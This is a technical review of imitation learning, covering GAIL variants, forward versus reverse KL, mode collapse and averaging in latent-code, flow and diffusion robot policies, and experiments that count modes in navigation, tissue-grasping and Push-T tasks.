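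A style input also makes an agent more predictable, since an operator can choose the style before a run. The operator can also choose a point between two styles. InfoGAIL's policy, given a code halfway between the inside and outside lanes, took a turn that Li and colleagues present as generalization to unseen cases. Wang and colleagues blend two vectors over 20 control steps to move a humanoid from one gait to another, which often works. Such blends can be useful for turns and gaits, but a code halfway between passing a car on the left and on the right might steer the agent at the car, an example of mode averaging caused by the operator's choice.

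### Does GAIL cover modes or seek them?

The researchers are partly making different comparisons. Ghasemipour and colleagues call GAIL's divergence mode-seeking relative to the forward KL of cloning, while Ke and colleagues call it mode-covering relative to reverse KL. Both can be right, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between the two. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that this divergence "may fall into either behavior class", depending on the task, the demonstrations and the starting point of training, although their abstract says that GAIL often interpolates between modes.

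Being in between isn't enough to predict the behavior in a given case, but we can calculate it for the two earlier examples, the steering problem with single Gaussians and the three-action problem. The middle column of the table shows the divergence that GAIL's reward lowers, and we discuss the last column below.

| Policy | Jensen-Shannon (reward −log(1 − D)) | Reverse KL minus twice Jensen-Shannon (reward log D) |
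|---|---|---|
| Steering: copy of the right-hand drivers | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Steering: wide Gaussian, mean 0, spread 1.02 | 0.26 | 3.2 |
| Steering: narrow Gaussian, mean 0, spread 0.2 | 0.67 | 7.8 |
| Three actions: always a | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Three actions: a and b 28% each, c 44% | 0.18 | infinite |

In the steering problem, Jensen-Shannon slightly favors copying one side over spreading across both. If the spread is fixed at 0.2, it strongly favors one side, while forward KL favors the middle. In the three-action problem, as shown earlier, Jensen-Shannon favors the policy that takes c 44% of the time. Whether it favors one mode or a mixture therefore depends on the available policies.

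The reward is another source of disagreement. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe GAIL as training the agent with log D, and the GAIL rewards tabulated earlier are of this kind. Ho and Ermon's algorithm uses −log(1 − D), as do Wang and colleagues and the Jensen-Shannon version of Ke and colleagues' f-VIM. Both rewards rise with D and stop changing the policy once it matches the demonstrators, but until then they reduce different divergences. With a perfect classifier, small steps toward a higher log D reduce the reverse KL minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This difference is itself an f-divergence, and it is infinite if the agent ever does something the demonstrators never do.

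Surveys of GANs make the same point about image generators. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) explains that the Jensen-Shannon term can't exceed log 2, so the reverse KL term dominates. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) adds that this modified loss promotes mode collapse. An agent trained with log D should therefore be more mode-seeking than one trained with Ho and Ermon's reward, which matches the last column of the table.

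But this can't explain why Wang and colleagues' walker lost diversity, because they used the reward that corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They attribute the lost diversity to the divergence, citing earlier work on GANs. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* instead attributes lost diversity in GANs to the training procedure.

### How adversarial training can lose modes

*Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) reviews one version of this explanation. GAN theory assumes that the generator minimizes its loss against the best possible classifier. In practice, training alternates between the two networks, and nothing in the procedure favors this order over the reverse, in which the generator is optimized against a fixed classifier. Against a fixed classifier, the generator does best by producing only the output that the classifier rates highest. The classifier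 then learns to reject that output and the generator switches to another, cycling through the modes without ever covering them all at once.

In the driver example, when a GAIL agent goes left 80% of the time, the rewards are 0.49 for left and 1.25 for right. An agent that fully optimized these rewards would always go right. In the next round, a perfect classifier would give a reward of 0.41 for right and an infinite one for left, so the agent would switch to always going left. TRPO's small steps reduce this overshooting, and if the policy can mix the two sides freely, a small enough step leads toward an even split. The outcome therefore depends on the step size and on how closely the classifier tracks the policy, neither of which is part of the divergence.

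GAIL also has an exploration problem that image generators don't. A GAN's generator gets a gradient through the classifier that shows how to make an image more convincing, but a GAIL agent gets only a score for each action it tries. Suppose its policy is a Gaussian centered on the right with a spread of 0.2, as in the steering example. It would steer clearly left about once in 30 trillion tries, so it would never learn that the classifier now gives going left a very high score. An entropy bonus might help if the spread were adjustable, but InfoGAIL's driving policies have a fixed spread, which makes the bonus a constant. Arumugam and colleagues likewise link some of their trouble with f-divergences to design choices inherited from *f-GAN* that don't suit policy gradients.

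The choice of divergence may still affect mode collapse. *A Unified f-divergence Framework Generalizing VAE and GAN* (2022) applied one framework with different divergences to images of handwritten digits, and the Jensen-Shannon version generated only two of the ten digits. This is one result on images, from a model that combines features of GANs and autoencoders, but it weakens the claim that the training procedure is the only cause of mode collapse.

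### Switching styles in the middle of a run

Li and colleagues observed a failure that fits neither "covering" nor "seeking". On the passing task, a car controlled by plain GAIL passed the other car on the right and then suddenly swung left. Ke and colleagues cite InfoGAIL as evidence that GAIL averages modes, but this car followed one route and then tried to join the other, rather than driving into the gap between them.

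Li and colleagues attribute the swing to the classifier, which evaluates one state-action pair at a time. The agent can score well if most of its pairs resemble the drivers' pairs, even if no driver would combine them in one run. The walker that "meshes" gaits may have the same problem. Like a policy copying the two drivers described earlier, it acts only on the current state, so it can't keep to one gait. If it blends styles within each run and produces much the same blend every time, it both mixes modes and lacks diversity.

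A check on individual actions could miss this failure, which is a problem for an agent that is supposed to be bounded. Holding a code fixed for the whole run helps because it gives the policy a memory of its style. InfoGAIL's bonus is still necessary. The GAIL baseline on the plane also took the code as an input, so its policy class allowed separate styles, but it didn't learn to use the code without the bonus. The failure in that experiment therefore came from the objective or the training, not from a limited policy class.

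### Letting the data choose the divergence

*f-GAIL* chooses the divergence during training, which could help if neither KL direction is right for every task. It uses a third network to represent the convex conjugate f\* from the *f-GAN* bound. The network's structure keeps f\* convex, and a shift after each update enforces the other requirement, f(1) = 0. The classifier and this network are trained to find the f-divergence that makes the agent look as different as possible from the demonstrators, and the agent is trained to reduce that difference.

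This definition takes the best divergence to be the largest, but no largest divergence exists unless the agent already matches the demonstrators, because doubling f doubles the divergence and still satisfies both requirements. Presumably the size of the network and the alternating updates keep the search finite. The learned function is therefore hard to interpret as the right measure for a task, although the functions learned for similar tasks looked similar.

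The experiments compared f-GAIL with other methods on six control tasks. The table gives average scores with four demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. AIRL and the reverse KL version of f-VIM use different bounds on the same divergence.

| Task (expert's score) | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | Reverse KL f-VIM | f-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4501) | 2211 | 4047 | 2276 | 3194 | 4481 |
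| Hopper (3593) | 3129 | 1413 | 2328 | 1200 | 2996 |
| Walker (5657) | 848 | 2728 | 1327 | 3577 | 4448 |

f-GAIL has the best score in most of the comparisons, but not in all of them as its text claims. Cloning beat it on Hopper with four demonstrations, and AIRL beat it on HalfCheetah with 25. The two reverse KL methods differ by 2,250 points on Walker, more than AIRL and GAIL do, which suggests that the way a method estimates a divergence can matter more than which divergence it is. And since a single trained policy supplied the demonstrations for each task, a high score can't tell us whether f-GAIL would keep several styles or pick one.

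### Human and synthetic demonstrations

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, ran a much larger comparison, training over 500,000 agents on ten tasks and varying more than 50 design choices. For each choice, they mainly report the 95th percentile of performance across random settings of the other choices, which approximates the best result a designer could get in about 13 tuning attempts.

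The best reward depended on who gave the demonstrations. AIRL's reward, which corresponds to reverse KL, did best with demonstrations from a trained agent, and GAIL's −log(1 − D), which corresponds to Jensen-Shannon, did best with human ones. FAIRL's reward did much worse than the others in the first round of experiments. These results are thin evidence that human variety calls for a less mode-seeking divergence. Only two of the ten tasks used human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, and the scores measure success at the task, so an agent could do well with one style or with several.

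The sign of the reward also complicates the comparison. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so an agent earns more by making its episodes longer, while log D is always negative and rewards ending them early. In tasks where a fall ends the episode, a positive reward encourages the agent to stay upright even if it isn't imitating the demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues found that −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on such tasks, but its advantage disappeared when they corrected for this bias. They conclude that much of the learning without the correction came from the bias. Studies that compare divergences by changing only the reward therefore also change how much the agent gains from staying alive.

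Even the method of rescaling the inputs often had a larger effect than the choice of reward. Orsini and colleagues warn that synthetic demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and nearly all of the evidence on adversarial imitation here, except InfoGAIL's driving data, comes from synthetic demonstrations. On the door task, agents trained on human demonstrations did better when the classifier compared only states and ignored actions.

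## Navigation and tissue grasping with known alternatives

Most of the adversarial imitation experiments measured only the agent's score. Datres and colleagues built tasks with known valid alternatives, so they could count how often a trained policy used each one and how often its actions fell between them. Their policies all learn to reproduce recorded actions, either one action per situation or the whole range, and none minimizes reverse KL. The results therefore show how different policy classes behave when trained to fit all the data.

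### Sixteen routes and two grasps

Each of the four navigation tasks has 1,000 demonstrated paths on a square map, one unit wide, with obstacles. Circle has two routes, and Sequential has four, from two successive left-or-right choices. Corridor has sixteen gaps between fifteen obstacles, and Radial has sixteen goals spaced evenly around the start. The policy receives one image of the map and outputs a complete path of 60 points, which it cannot correct along the way. A run succeeds if the path avoids every obstacle, ends within 0.1 of a valid endpoint and is at least 80% as long as the average demonstration.

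The regression policy outputs one path per picture, while the others can produce several. Some draw a random hidden code and decode it into a path. Of these, one has a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard distribution, one picks from a short list of codes, and one uses a learned sampler. The flow and diffusion policies turn random noise directly into a path, with flow taking 10 steps and diffusion 100. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

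| Policy | Circle (2 routes) | Sequential (4) | Corridor (16) | Radial (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Code with penalty | 96% | 94% | 47% | 48% |
| Code from a list | 57% | 67% | 52% | 52% |
| Code with learned sampler | 100% | 96% | 48% | 46% |
| Flow from noise to path | 94% | 91% | 44% | 49% |
| Diffusion from noise to path | 100% | 89% | 41% | 44% |

Regression averaged the routes on every task and never succeeded, whereas the policy with a list of codes was unstable. On Sequential, it scored 67% for success and 67% on both measures of how many routes it used, as it would if two training runs were perfect and one failed completely.

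On the two 16-way tasks, the policies that can produce several routes covered 94% to 100% of them but succeeded in only about 34% to 52% of runs. (The 34% belongs to a variant that matches only the overall distribution of codes. The paper's text gives the lower figure as 37%.) A route counts as covered if at least one run in 200 follows it successfully, which is a low bar, since at a success rate of 48% the average route gets about six successful runs in 200. The successful runs were spread almost evenly over the routes, so these policies cover the modes, but in about half of their runs they do something no demonstrator did.

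The physical task is based on digestive tract surgery, in which an assistant often has to hold the small bowel out of the way. A robotic instrument must grasp a piece of bowel in a model abdomen while avoiding a marked area that represents something delicate, such as a tumor. The instrument can grasp safely on either side of this area, and the researchers recorded 45 demonstrations for each side. They tested each policy 20 times.

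| Policy | Entropy of the choice of side (bits) | Grasps in the marked area | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Flow from noise to action | 1.00 | 1 | 19 |
| Code with penalty | 0.88 | 2 | 17 |
| Code with learned sampler | 0.76 | 0 | 16 |
| Codes matched overall, kernel method | 0.98 | 3 | 13 |
| Codes matched overall, transport method | 0 | 2 | 17 |

An entropy of 1 bit means an even split between the sides, and 0.88 bits means a 70/30 split. The last policy in the table lost one of the two grasps during training and still succeeded 85% of the time. This supports Ke and colleagues' argument that copying one mode can be good enough, although the collapse here was accidental and not caused by reverse KL.

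Collapse didn't make the policy measurably safer than the others, though. The collapsed policy grasped the marked area twice, while the flow policy, which used both sides equally, did so once. Seventeen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 62% to 97%, so the table doesn't establish a ranking among the policies that succeeded 16 times or more. As with the evenly split drivers, the data don't determine which grasp another training run would keep.

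The even split between the two sides may also have made regression look worse than it would on other data. Datres and colleagues trained their code-based policies to minimize absolute error, and if they did the same for regression, the best single prediction is the median of the demonstrated values. When the two sides are equally common, any value between them is a median. With 60 demonstrations on one side and 30 on the other, the median lies among the 60, so regression might have learned the more common grasp. Regression trained on squared error would still have predicted an average.

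### How a penalty erases the hidden code

Code-based policies, also known as latent-variable policies, train much like Wang and colleagues' autoencoder: an encoder compresses the demonstrated action into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the action from the code and the state. When the policy runs, there is no demonstrated action to encode, so it draws the code from a distribution called the prior. Training therefore has to keep the encoder's codes similar to the prior's:

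loss = reconstruction error + β · KL(encoder's codes || prior)

This KL averages the penalty on each demonstration's codes. It is zero only if the encoder produces the same distribution of codes for every demonstration, in which case the code carries no information about which mode the demonstrator chose.

Datres and colleagues calculate how large the KL has to be for the code to be useful. Let K be the number of modes, and let ρ be the probability that the decoder, given the code of a demonstration, produces an action outside that demonstration's mode. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, then gives

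KL ≥ H(M) − H_b(ρ) − ρ log(K − 1)

where H(M) is the entropy of the mode, which is log K if the modes are equally common, and H_b(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

There is also an upper limit. A policy that ignores its code altogether has a KL of zero and some reconstruction error C. A fully trained policy can't have a higher loss than this, and its reconstruction error can't be negative, so β times its KL is at most C. Combining the two limits gives

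β ≤ C / [H(M) − H_b(ρ) − ρ log(K − 1)]

For Circle, K is 2 and C is 0.459. To recover the right side 90% of the time, the code needs at least 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, so β can't exceed 0.459 / 0.368 = 1.25. Sequential has four modes and a C of 0.347, so the requirement rises to 0.951 nats and the limit on β falls to 0.365.

In training, the codes failed well below these limits. On Circle, the policy chose the wrong side 5% of the time at β = 0.1 and 31% of the time at β = 0.31, and the code was useless at β = 0.62. On Sequential, the code was useless at β = 0.04, about one-ninth of the limit. Once the code was useless, the decoder behaved like regression and the success rate was zero. Too large a penalty therefore leads to the mode averaging that the code was supposed to prevent.

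Sequential failed at a much lower β than Circle because its code reduced the reconstruction error by much less per nat. In a run where the code worked, knowing the route used 1.437 nats and reduced the error from 0.347 to 0.307. Using the code therefore gives a lower loss than ignoring it only if β is below 0.040 / 1.437, or about 0.028. The same calculation gives 0.25 for Circle. The researchers recommend setting β to half the break-even value, and every run at or below that recommendation met the 90% target.

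ACT, a widely used robot policy of this kind, has a default β of 10, which Datres and colleagues say is likely to produce policies with a single mode. If actions run from −1 to 1, as in their experiments, a policy that always outputs zero has an average absolute error of at most 1. In their formula, C is therefore at most 1 and the KL at most 0.1 nats. With two equally common modes, a code carrying so little information leaves the decoder wrong about the mode at least 28% of the time.

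This failure comes from overweighting the penalty, not directly from forward KL. For one value of β, the loss is a bound on the likelihood of the demonstrations, as in Wang and colleagues' autoencoder. If the reconstruction error is an average over the 120 numbers in a path, that value is 1/120 of the noise scale the model assumes in each number. A β of 10 would then be right only if the noise scale were 1,200, though the actions range from −1 to 1. Overweighting the penalty amounts to assuming that the demonstrators' actions are mostly noise, in which case it would be reasonable to ignore the difference between left and right.

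A very small β causes the opposite problem. On Circle, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 lowered the success rate from 97% to 77%, although the code identified the side perfectly. The encoder's codes had moved away from the prior, so at run time the policy sometimes drew codes that the decoder had not learned to decode. Two of the other policies match the overall distribution of codes to the prior but let the codes for individual demonstrations differ. This avoids the limit on β but doesn't guarantee that codes from the prior decode to valid paths. Across the four navigation tasks, the kernel version produced valid paths 72% of the time from encoded demonstrations and 57% of the time from the prior, compared with 65% and 61% for the version with the ordinary penalty.

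### Stretching noise into separate routes

Flow and diffusion policies have no hidden code to erase, but they are limited by the smoothness constraint from the steering example, where matching the drivers required a slope of more than 60.

Datres and colleagues extend this idea to any number of modes and any number of dimensions. Let L be the steepest slope of the map from noise to action, meaning the most that the action can change per unit change in the noise. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two modes. The number of modes that each get more than a share τ of the probability is then at most

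1 + [2 (√(2π) |Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π) τ)] · L/Δ

rounded down, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof takes the set of noise values that lead to each mode. Two of these sets must be at least Δ/L apart, because the map can't cross the gap between modes any faster. Each set therefore has a margin around it that no other set's margin overlaps, and a theorem about Gaussian distributions gives the least probability that a set and its margin can have. All these probabilities have to fit into a total of one.

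For τ = 1%, the bound is about 1 + 545 · L/Δ. Even a map with L/Δ = 1 could reach hundreds of modes, so this bound on its own rarely matters. A second bound, on the probability B that the policy produces an action outside every mode, is more useful:

B ≥ (N − 1) · φ(Φ⁻¹(τ)) · Δ / (2L)

Here N is the number of modes above the threshold and φ is the normal density, which is 0.0267 at τ = 1%. For sixteen modes, B is at least 0.2/(L/Δ), so limiting invalid actions to 1% requires L/Δ of at least 20, compared with 4 for four modes and 1.3 for two.

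To estimate the slopes, the researchers took pairs of noise vectors that led to different routes, moved from one vector to the other in 100 small steps, and measured how abruptly the path changed. For the flow policy, L/Δ was 7.9 on Circle and 17.7 on Sequential, but only 1.7 on Corridor and 2.6 on Radial. These are lower limits. On Circle, the route changed within a single step, so the true slope could be much steeper. On Corridor and Radial, about half of the points between the paired noise vectors gave invalid paths (46% to 59%, depending on whether one uses the paper's text or its table).

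However, smoothness seems to explain only part of the failures on the 16-way tasks. With the measured slopes, the second bound guarantees that at least 11% of paths are invalid on Corridor and 8% on Radial, but the flow policy failed 56% and 51% of the time. Raising the threshold to 2%, closer to the 3% of runs that an average route got, increases the guaranteed share to at most 22% and 14%. The guaranteed shares are smaller if the true slopes are steeper than the measured ones.

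The code-based policies provide another reason for doubt. Given codes computed from demonstrations, they produced valid paths 65% to 72% of the time, averaged across the four tasks. Two of those tasks are easy. If the policies succeeded about 95% of the time on the easy tasks, as they did when run normally, they succeeded only 35% to 50% of the time on the 16-way tasks. The remaining attempts failed even though the codes came from real routes, so either the codes of neighboring routes overlapped or the decoder drew the routes too inaccurately for narrow gaps. Determining how much of the failure comes from having many modes would require a policy trained on only one of the sixteen routes.

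### Counting the modes in robot data

Most robot datasets don't label the alternatives they contain. Datres and colleagues estimate the number of alternatives by choosing a recorded state, finding similar states in other demonstrations of the same task, and comparing the next 10 or 30 actions. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the states and actions together, so that differences between nearby states aren't counted as differences in strategy. They then count the separate peaks in the resulting distribution of actions, ignoring any with less than 2.5% of the probability. On the four navigation tasks, which had 2, 4, 16 and 16 alternatives, the estimates were 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92.

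| Dataset | Modes per situation, next 10 actions | Next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

The first five are common simulation benchmarks, and researchers had used several of them to show that their policies could represent many modes. In Kitchen, for example, a robot arm completes household subtasks in varying orders.

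These averages can hide important choices. If a driver chooses between left and right only at an obstacle that appears once every 100 steps, the average might be 1.01 even though every trip includes that choice. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity may be concentrated at the start or at branching points. The estimates also depend on how many demonstrations pass close to each state. When the researchers counted only very similar states as neighbors, the estimate for Kitchen fell to 1, possibly because too few demonstrations remained to reveal a second mode.

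On the simulation benchmarks, plain regression was competitive. On BlockPush it completed 1.99 of 2 goals on average, while the flow policy completed 0.47 at the end of training and 1.61 at its best checkpoint. On Meta-World it succeeded in 58% of runs, compared with 34% for flow and 74% for the best code-based policy. Regression did clearly worse than the flow policy on Push-T with state information as input, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.83.

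The regression policy also varied its behavior across runs on BlockPush, although it always takes the same action in a given state. It pushed the two blocks in either order about equally often (an entropy of 0.98 bits), presumably because the starting positions differed. Variety across runs is therefore poor evidence that a policy represents several modes in any one state.

### What else makes generative policies succeed

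If the benchmarks contain so few modes, the success of flow and diffusion policies on them needs another explanation. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies with regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architecture for both. Earlier comparisons had usually paired regression with older, weaker networks. With the same architecture, flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, all requiring high precision, such as hanging a tool on a frame.

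The researchers then tested whether several modes could explain the remaining gap. They drew many actions from the flow policy in the situations that seemed most ambiguous and found a single cluster each time. They also replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples. Averaging distinct modes should produce actions that fail, but success rates dropped by only 2 to 4 percentage points, for example from 80% to 76% on the tool-hanging task. However, these tests examine the trained policy and provide little evidence about the data. On Push-T, every sampled path went around the same side of the block, which mode collapse would also produce.

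In the last test, Pan and colleagues recorded new tool-hanging demonstrations from a flow policy with its randomness switched off, so the demonstrator always did the same thing in the same state. Flow still beat regression, 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% on the original human demonstrations. As the researchers conclude, multiple modes can't explain the whole gap, but more than half of it disappeared along with the human variation. That reduction could come from removing distinct strategies, or equally from removing the pauses and other inconsistencies in human demonstrations.

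To find out what else helps, they separated three ingredients of a flow policy: learning a distribution of actions, adding noise during training, and computing the action in several steps, each with its own training target. Their minimal iterative policy leaves out the distribution learning. It trains one network on two regression problems. In the first, the network predicts the action from the observation alone. In the second, it also receives a mixture of 90% of the true action and 10% random noise, and must recover the true action. When the policy runs, it makes a first prediction, scales it by 0.9, feeds it back into the network and uses the second prediction as the action.

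This policy performed about as well as flow. On the hardest group of LIBERO tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. Adding only noise did not improve on regression, and adding only the second step did worse.

This minimal policy would fail in the steering example. With drivers split evenly between left and right, the first prediction is 0, and by symmetry the second is also 0, so the car hits the obstacle every time. Even a 55% to 45% split would move the second prediction only to about 0.3, which is still inside the obstacle. The policy's success on robot benchmarks is therefore good evidence that those benchmarks seldom require a choice between separate modes. Pan and colleagues also show that when the data contain two behaviors in the same state, regression predicts an action between them.

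The researchers attribute the advantage of flow and the minimal policy to how they behave when the robot drifts into unfamiliar states, where both stay closer to the kind of actions experts take. They slightly perturbed the robot's course and measured how far each policy's action fell outside the range of expert actions in neighboring states. Flow and the minimal policy departed less from that range than regression did, although all of them had similar errors on held-out demonstrations. Staying near the range of expert actions is close to what makes an agent bounded, and neither KL direction alone rewards it when training uses only demonstrated states. The researchers don't know why several training steps have this effect.

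### What benchmark wins can support

Designers who favor covering the modes often cite the success of diffusion policies, and those who favor picking one cite the success of adversarial methods that use reverse KL. On benchmarks with about one mode per situation, these successes are weak evidence about which objective is better. Forward and reverse KL have the same optimum if the policy class includes the demonstrators' behavior, and with one mode per situation even a simple class may come close to including it. Score differences then have to come from something else, such as the network, the number of actions predicted at once, how a method estimates its divergence, or how it behaves in unfamiliar states.

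The variety of the demonstrations can also decide a benchmark result. In *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated simulated demonstrations in which the robot arm's paths to its target varied by a controlled amount. They measured variety by aligning the paths to the target, scaling them to the same length, and combining the number of independent ways their shapes varied with the total amount of variation. For a diffusion policy trained from scratch, success first rose with variety, as the policy learned to recover from more starting positions, and then fell. For π0.5, a large model already trained on other robot data, more variety mostly lowered success.

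The same pattern appeared on a real robot arm. Stacking cubes worked best with moderate variety, while placing a toy in a basket and opening a drawer only got worse as variety increased. Luo and colleagues attribute the declines to conflicting strategies. But in their simulated datasets, the approach direction was either fixed or spread evenly around a full circle, so the demonstrations formed a continuous ring without separate modes. Their average is a straight descent, which is a good way to reach the target. On the real arm they used ACT, so if they kept its default β of 10, a latent code that carried no information could also have contributed to the declines.

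Pretrained models that follow many instructions may be a different case. Pan and colleagues leave open how many modes appear when one policy learns many tasks, and Datres and colleagues leave open how many appear in large datasets from real robots. The figure of 1.01 to 1.03 modes per situation in LIBERO comes from comparing demonstrations that share an instruction. If the instruction were vague or missing, demonstrations of different tasks could start from the same state and lead to different actions, and a policy that averaged them might complete none of the tasks.

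## Diffusion policies that keep only one way to push an object

Most robot benchmarks contain about one mode per situation, so they rarely test whether a policy keeps several. In Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a matching target, the only real choice arises when the block starts rotated by 180 degrees and the robot can turn it clockwise or counterclockwise. Researchers expected diffusion policies to learn both directions, partly because the policies' training loss is related to forward KL.

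### How a diffusion policy learns

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, adapted for robots a method that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, had used to generate images. The policy outputs a chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a recorded chunk a and the observation that came with it.
2. Pick a noise level at random and draw a vector ε of Gaussian noise.
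3. Mix the two: noisy chunk = √ᾱ · a + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε, where ᾱ falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest.
4. Give the network the noisy chunk, the noise level and the observation, and adjust it to reduce the squared error between ε and its prediction of ε.

To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, adding a little fresh noise along the way. The robot carries out part of the resulting chunk of actions, and then the policy computes a new chunk from the latest observation.

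Chi and colleagues expected both the starting noise and the noise added later to produce variety. They illustrated this with a Push-T position from which the robot can go around either side of the block. Their policy used both sides across runs but kept to one side within each run. Two older kinds of policy favored one side, and a third failed to commit to either.

### The link to forward KL

Ho and colleagues show that the negative log-likelihood of the data, which behavior cloning minimizes, is at most a sum of several terms. Nearly all of these terms are KL divergences between two Gaussians, with one divergence for each noise level. Because the method fixes the variances, each divergence reduces to the squared error in the predicted noise, multiplied by a weight that depends on the noise level. Minimizing the weighted sum therefore lowers an upper bound on the forward KL.

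"Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" then dropped the weights on the loss terms, which improved the images. On CIFAR-10, the FID score, where lower is better, fell from 13.51 to 3.17, while the upper bound on the negative log-likelihood got slightly worse. Diffusion policies use this unweighted loss.

Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, prove that one weighting makes the loss an upper bound on the forward KL, apart from a term that training doesn't affect. They note that other weightings don't promote high likelihood in general. *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives* (2025) shows that typical reweighted losses are still valid bounds up to a constant, but the weighting of an image model called iDDPM is an exception. Chi and colleagues took their noise schedule from iDDPM. With that schedule, the unweighted loss emphasizes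 middle noise levels more than the likelihood bound does, so the usual diffusion policy may not have this guarantee.

The weights matter less if the network is flexible enough. At each noise level, the best prediction is the average of the noise vectors that could have produced the noisy chunk. A network that makes this prediction at every level minimizes the loss whatever the weights are, and sampling from it in many small steps reproduces the demonstrators' distribution. The choice of f-divergence also stops mattering if the network is flexible enough.

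### Ten training runs

In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the expectation on Push-T with 206 demonstrations. They made half of every training batch a mirror image of the other half, so both directions were equally represented in each batch. They trained ten policies that differed only in the random seed and ran each one 50 times from the same starting position.

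On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs turned the block in that policy's preferred direction. Eight of the ten policies never used the other direction, and the remaining two used it in about 12% of their runs. The preferred direction differed between seeds. This makes a leftover bias in the data an unlikely cause, because it would have pushed every policy the same way. (The paper lists the demonstrations as 43.1% one way and 56.9% the other, presumably before mirroring.)

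A policy that always turns the block one way has an infinite forward KL from these demonstrators and a reverse KL of at least log 2, as does a policy that copies the right-hand drivers in the steering example. Agents trained on a loss related to forward KL thus ended up looking like reverse KL optima. The collapse didn't hurt the usual score, because the block still covered 95.2% of the target on average.

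Collapse was also common on the other six tasks. On two tasks with two robot arms, where either arm could go first, the policy started with the same arm in about 96% of runs. On each of two tasks where a real humanoid robot could use either hand, it always used the same one. The other two tasks could each be done in four ways, and in both, one of the four never appeared.

Diffusion policies don't always collapse, though. On the navigation tasks from the previous section, they covered nearly all of the sixteen routes. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on driving, reports that a basic diffusion policy could produce both left and right decisions when it had no route to follow, although its driving was inconsistent.

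### What went wrong in the network

The collapse could come from the trained network or from the sampling procedure, which has a limited number of steps. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues replaced the network with an exact denoiser computed directly from the recorded chunks for the same observation.

The steering example shows what an exact denoiser does. Suppose the drivers steer at exactly −1 or +1, equally often, and x is a steering value after adding noise with standard deviation σ. The best guess of the original value is then

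tanh(x / σ²)

With a lot of noise (σ = 2), an input of 0.5 gives a guess of 0.12, close to the average of left and right. With less noise (σ = 0.5), the same input gives 0.96. The guess is nearly the same for all inputs at first, then separates sharply into left and right as the noise falls. Predicting an average at high noise levels is therefore correct and doesn't itself cause collapse.

With the same sampling procedure, the exact denoiser produced both directions about equally often, so the sampler wasn't the cause. The researchers then gave the exact denoiser and the ten trained networks the same 256 samples of starting noise and matched each output to the most similar expert chunk. The exact denoiser's outputs matched 174 different chunks, while the trained networks' outputs matched 2.6 on average, and three of the networks matched only one. The comparison favors the exact denoiser,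 which by construction reproduces recorded chunks. Even so, the trained networks had lost one of the two directions and nearly all of the variety within the direction they kept.

A second measurement shows where this happened. The researchers moved the noisy input along the line between the centers of the two directions and recorded how much the predicted action changed. At the noise level where the two directions begin to separate, the prediction changed by 4.29 with the exact denoiser but by only 0.24 (5.6% as much) with the trained network.

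In the steering example, a network that responds to its input only 5.6% as strongly as it should, and has a constant bias of 0.1 to the right, would predict between 0.04 and 0.16 for every input. Every sample would therefore drift right, whatever noise it started from. The bias can be an accident of training, which would explain why the direction depends on the seed.

Dropping a mode is a different failure from the one in Datres and colleagues' bound, where smoothness forces a policy that keeps several modes to put some probability between them. A policy that drops a mode avoids that problem.

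The cause of the network's weak response is less clear. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the random pairing of chunks and noise in training. Robot actions have few dimensions, so chunks from different modes are close together, and adding noise makes them overlap. Similar noisy inputs then have conflicting targets, and the network has to learn to separate them precisely from limited data. But the exact denoiser is derived for the same random pairing and still separates the two directions, so random pairing can only make the separation harder to learn.

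### Matching noise to actions

The remedy changes which noise vector is paired with each chunk. For each batch, the program draws as many noise vectors as there are chunks, then pairs them using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for one-to-one matching, so that the total distance between chunks and noise is as small as possible. If a batch contains the steering values −1 and +1 and the noise draws are 0.3 and −0.8, the program pairs −0.8 with −1 and 0.3 with +1. Over many batches, the network learns to map noise on the left to steering left, so it no longer has to split a shared region in two. The noise vectors, the network and the sampling procedure stay the same.

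Matching raised the network's response on Push-T from 0.24 to 1.93, which is 45% of the exact denoiser's response. The table gives the share of runs that pushed the object the way the ordinary policy did least often. Success on Push-T is the share of the target that the block covers.

| Task | Valid ways | Least-used way, ordinary / matched | Success, ordinary / matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2 | 2.4% / 35.0% | 95.2% / 95.4% |
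| Stack blocks | 2 | 3.3% / 20.0% | 96.7% / 96.7% |
| Place bread | 2 | 4.4% / 33.3% | 100% / 97.8% |
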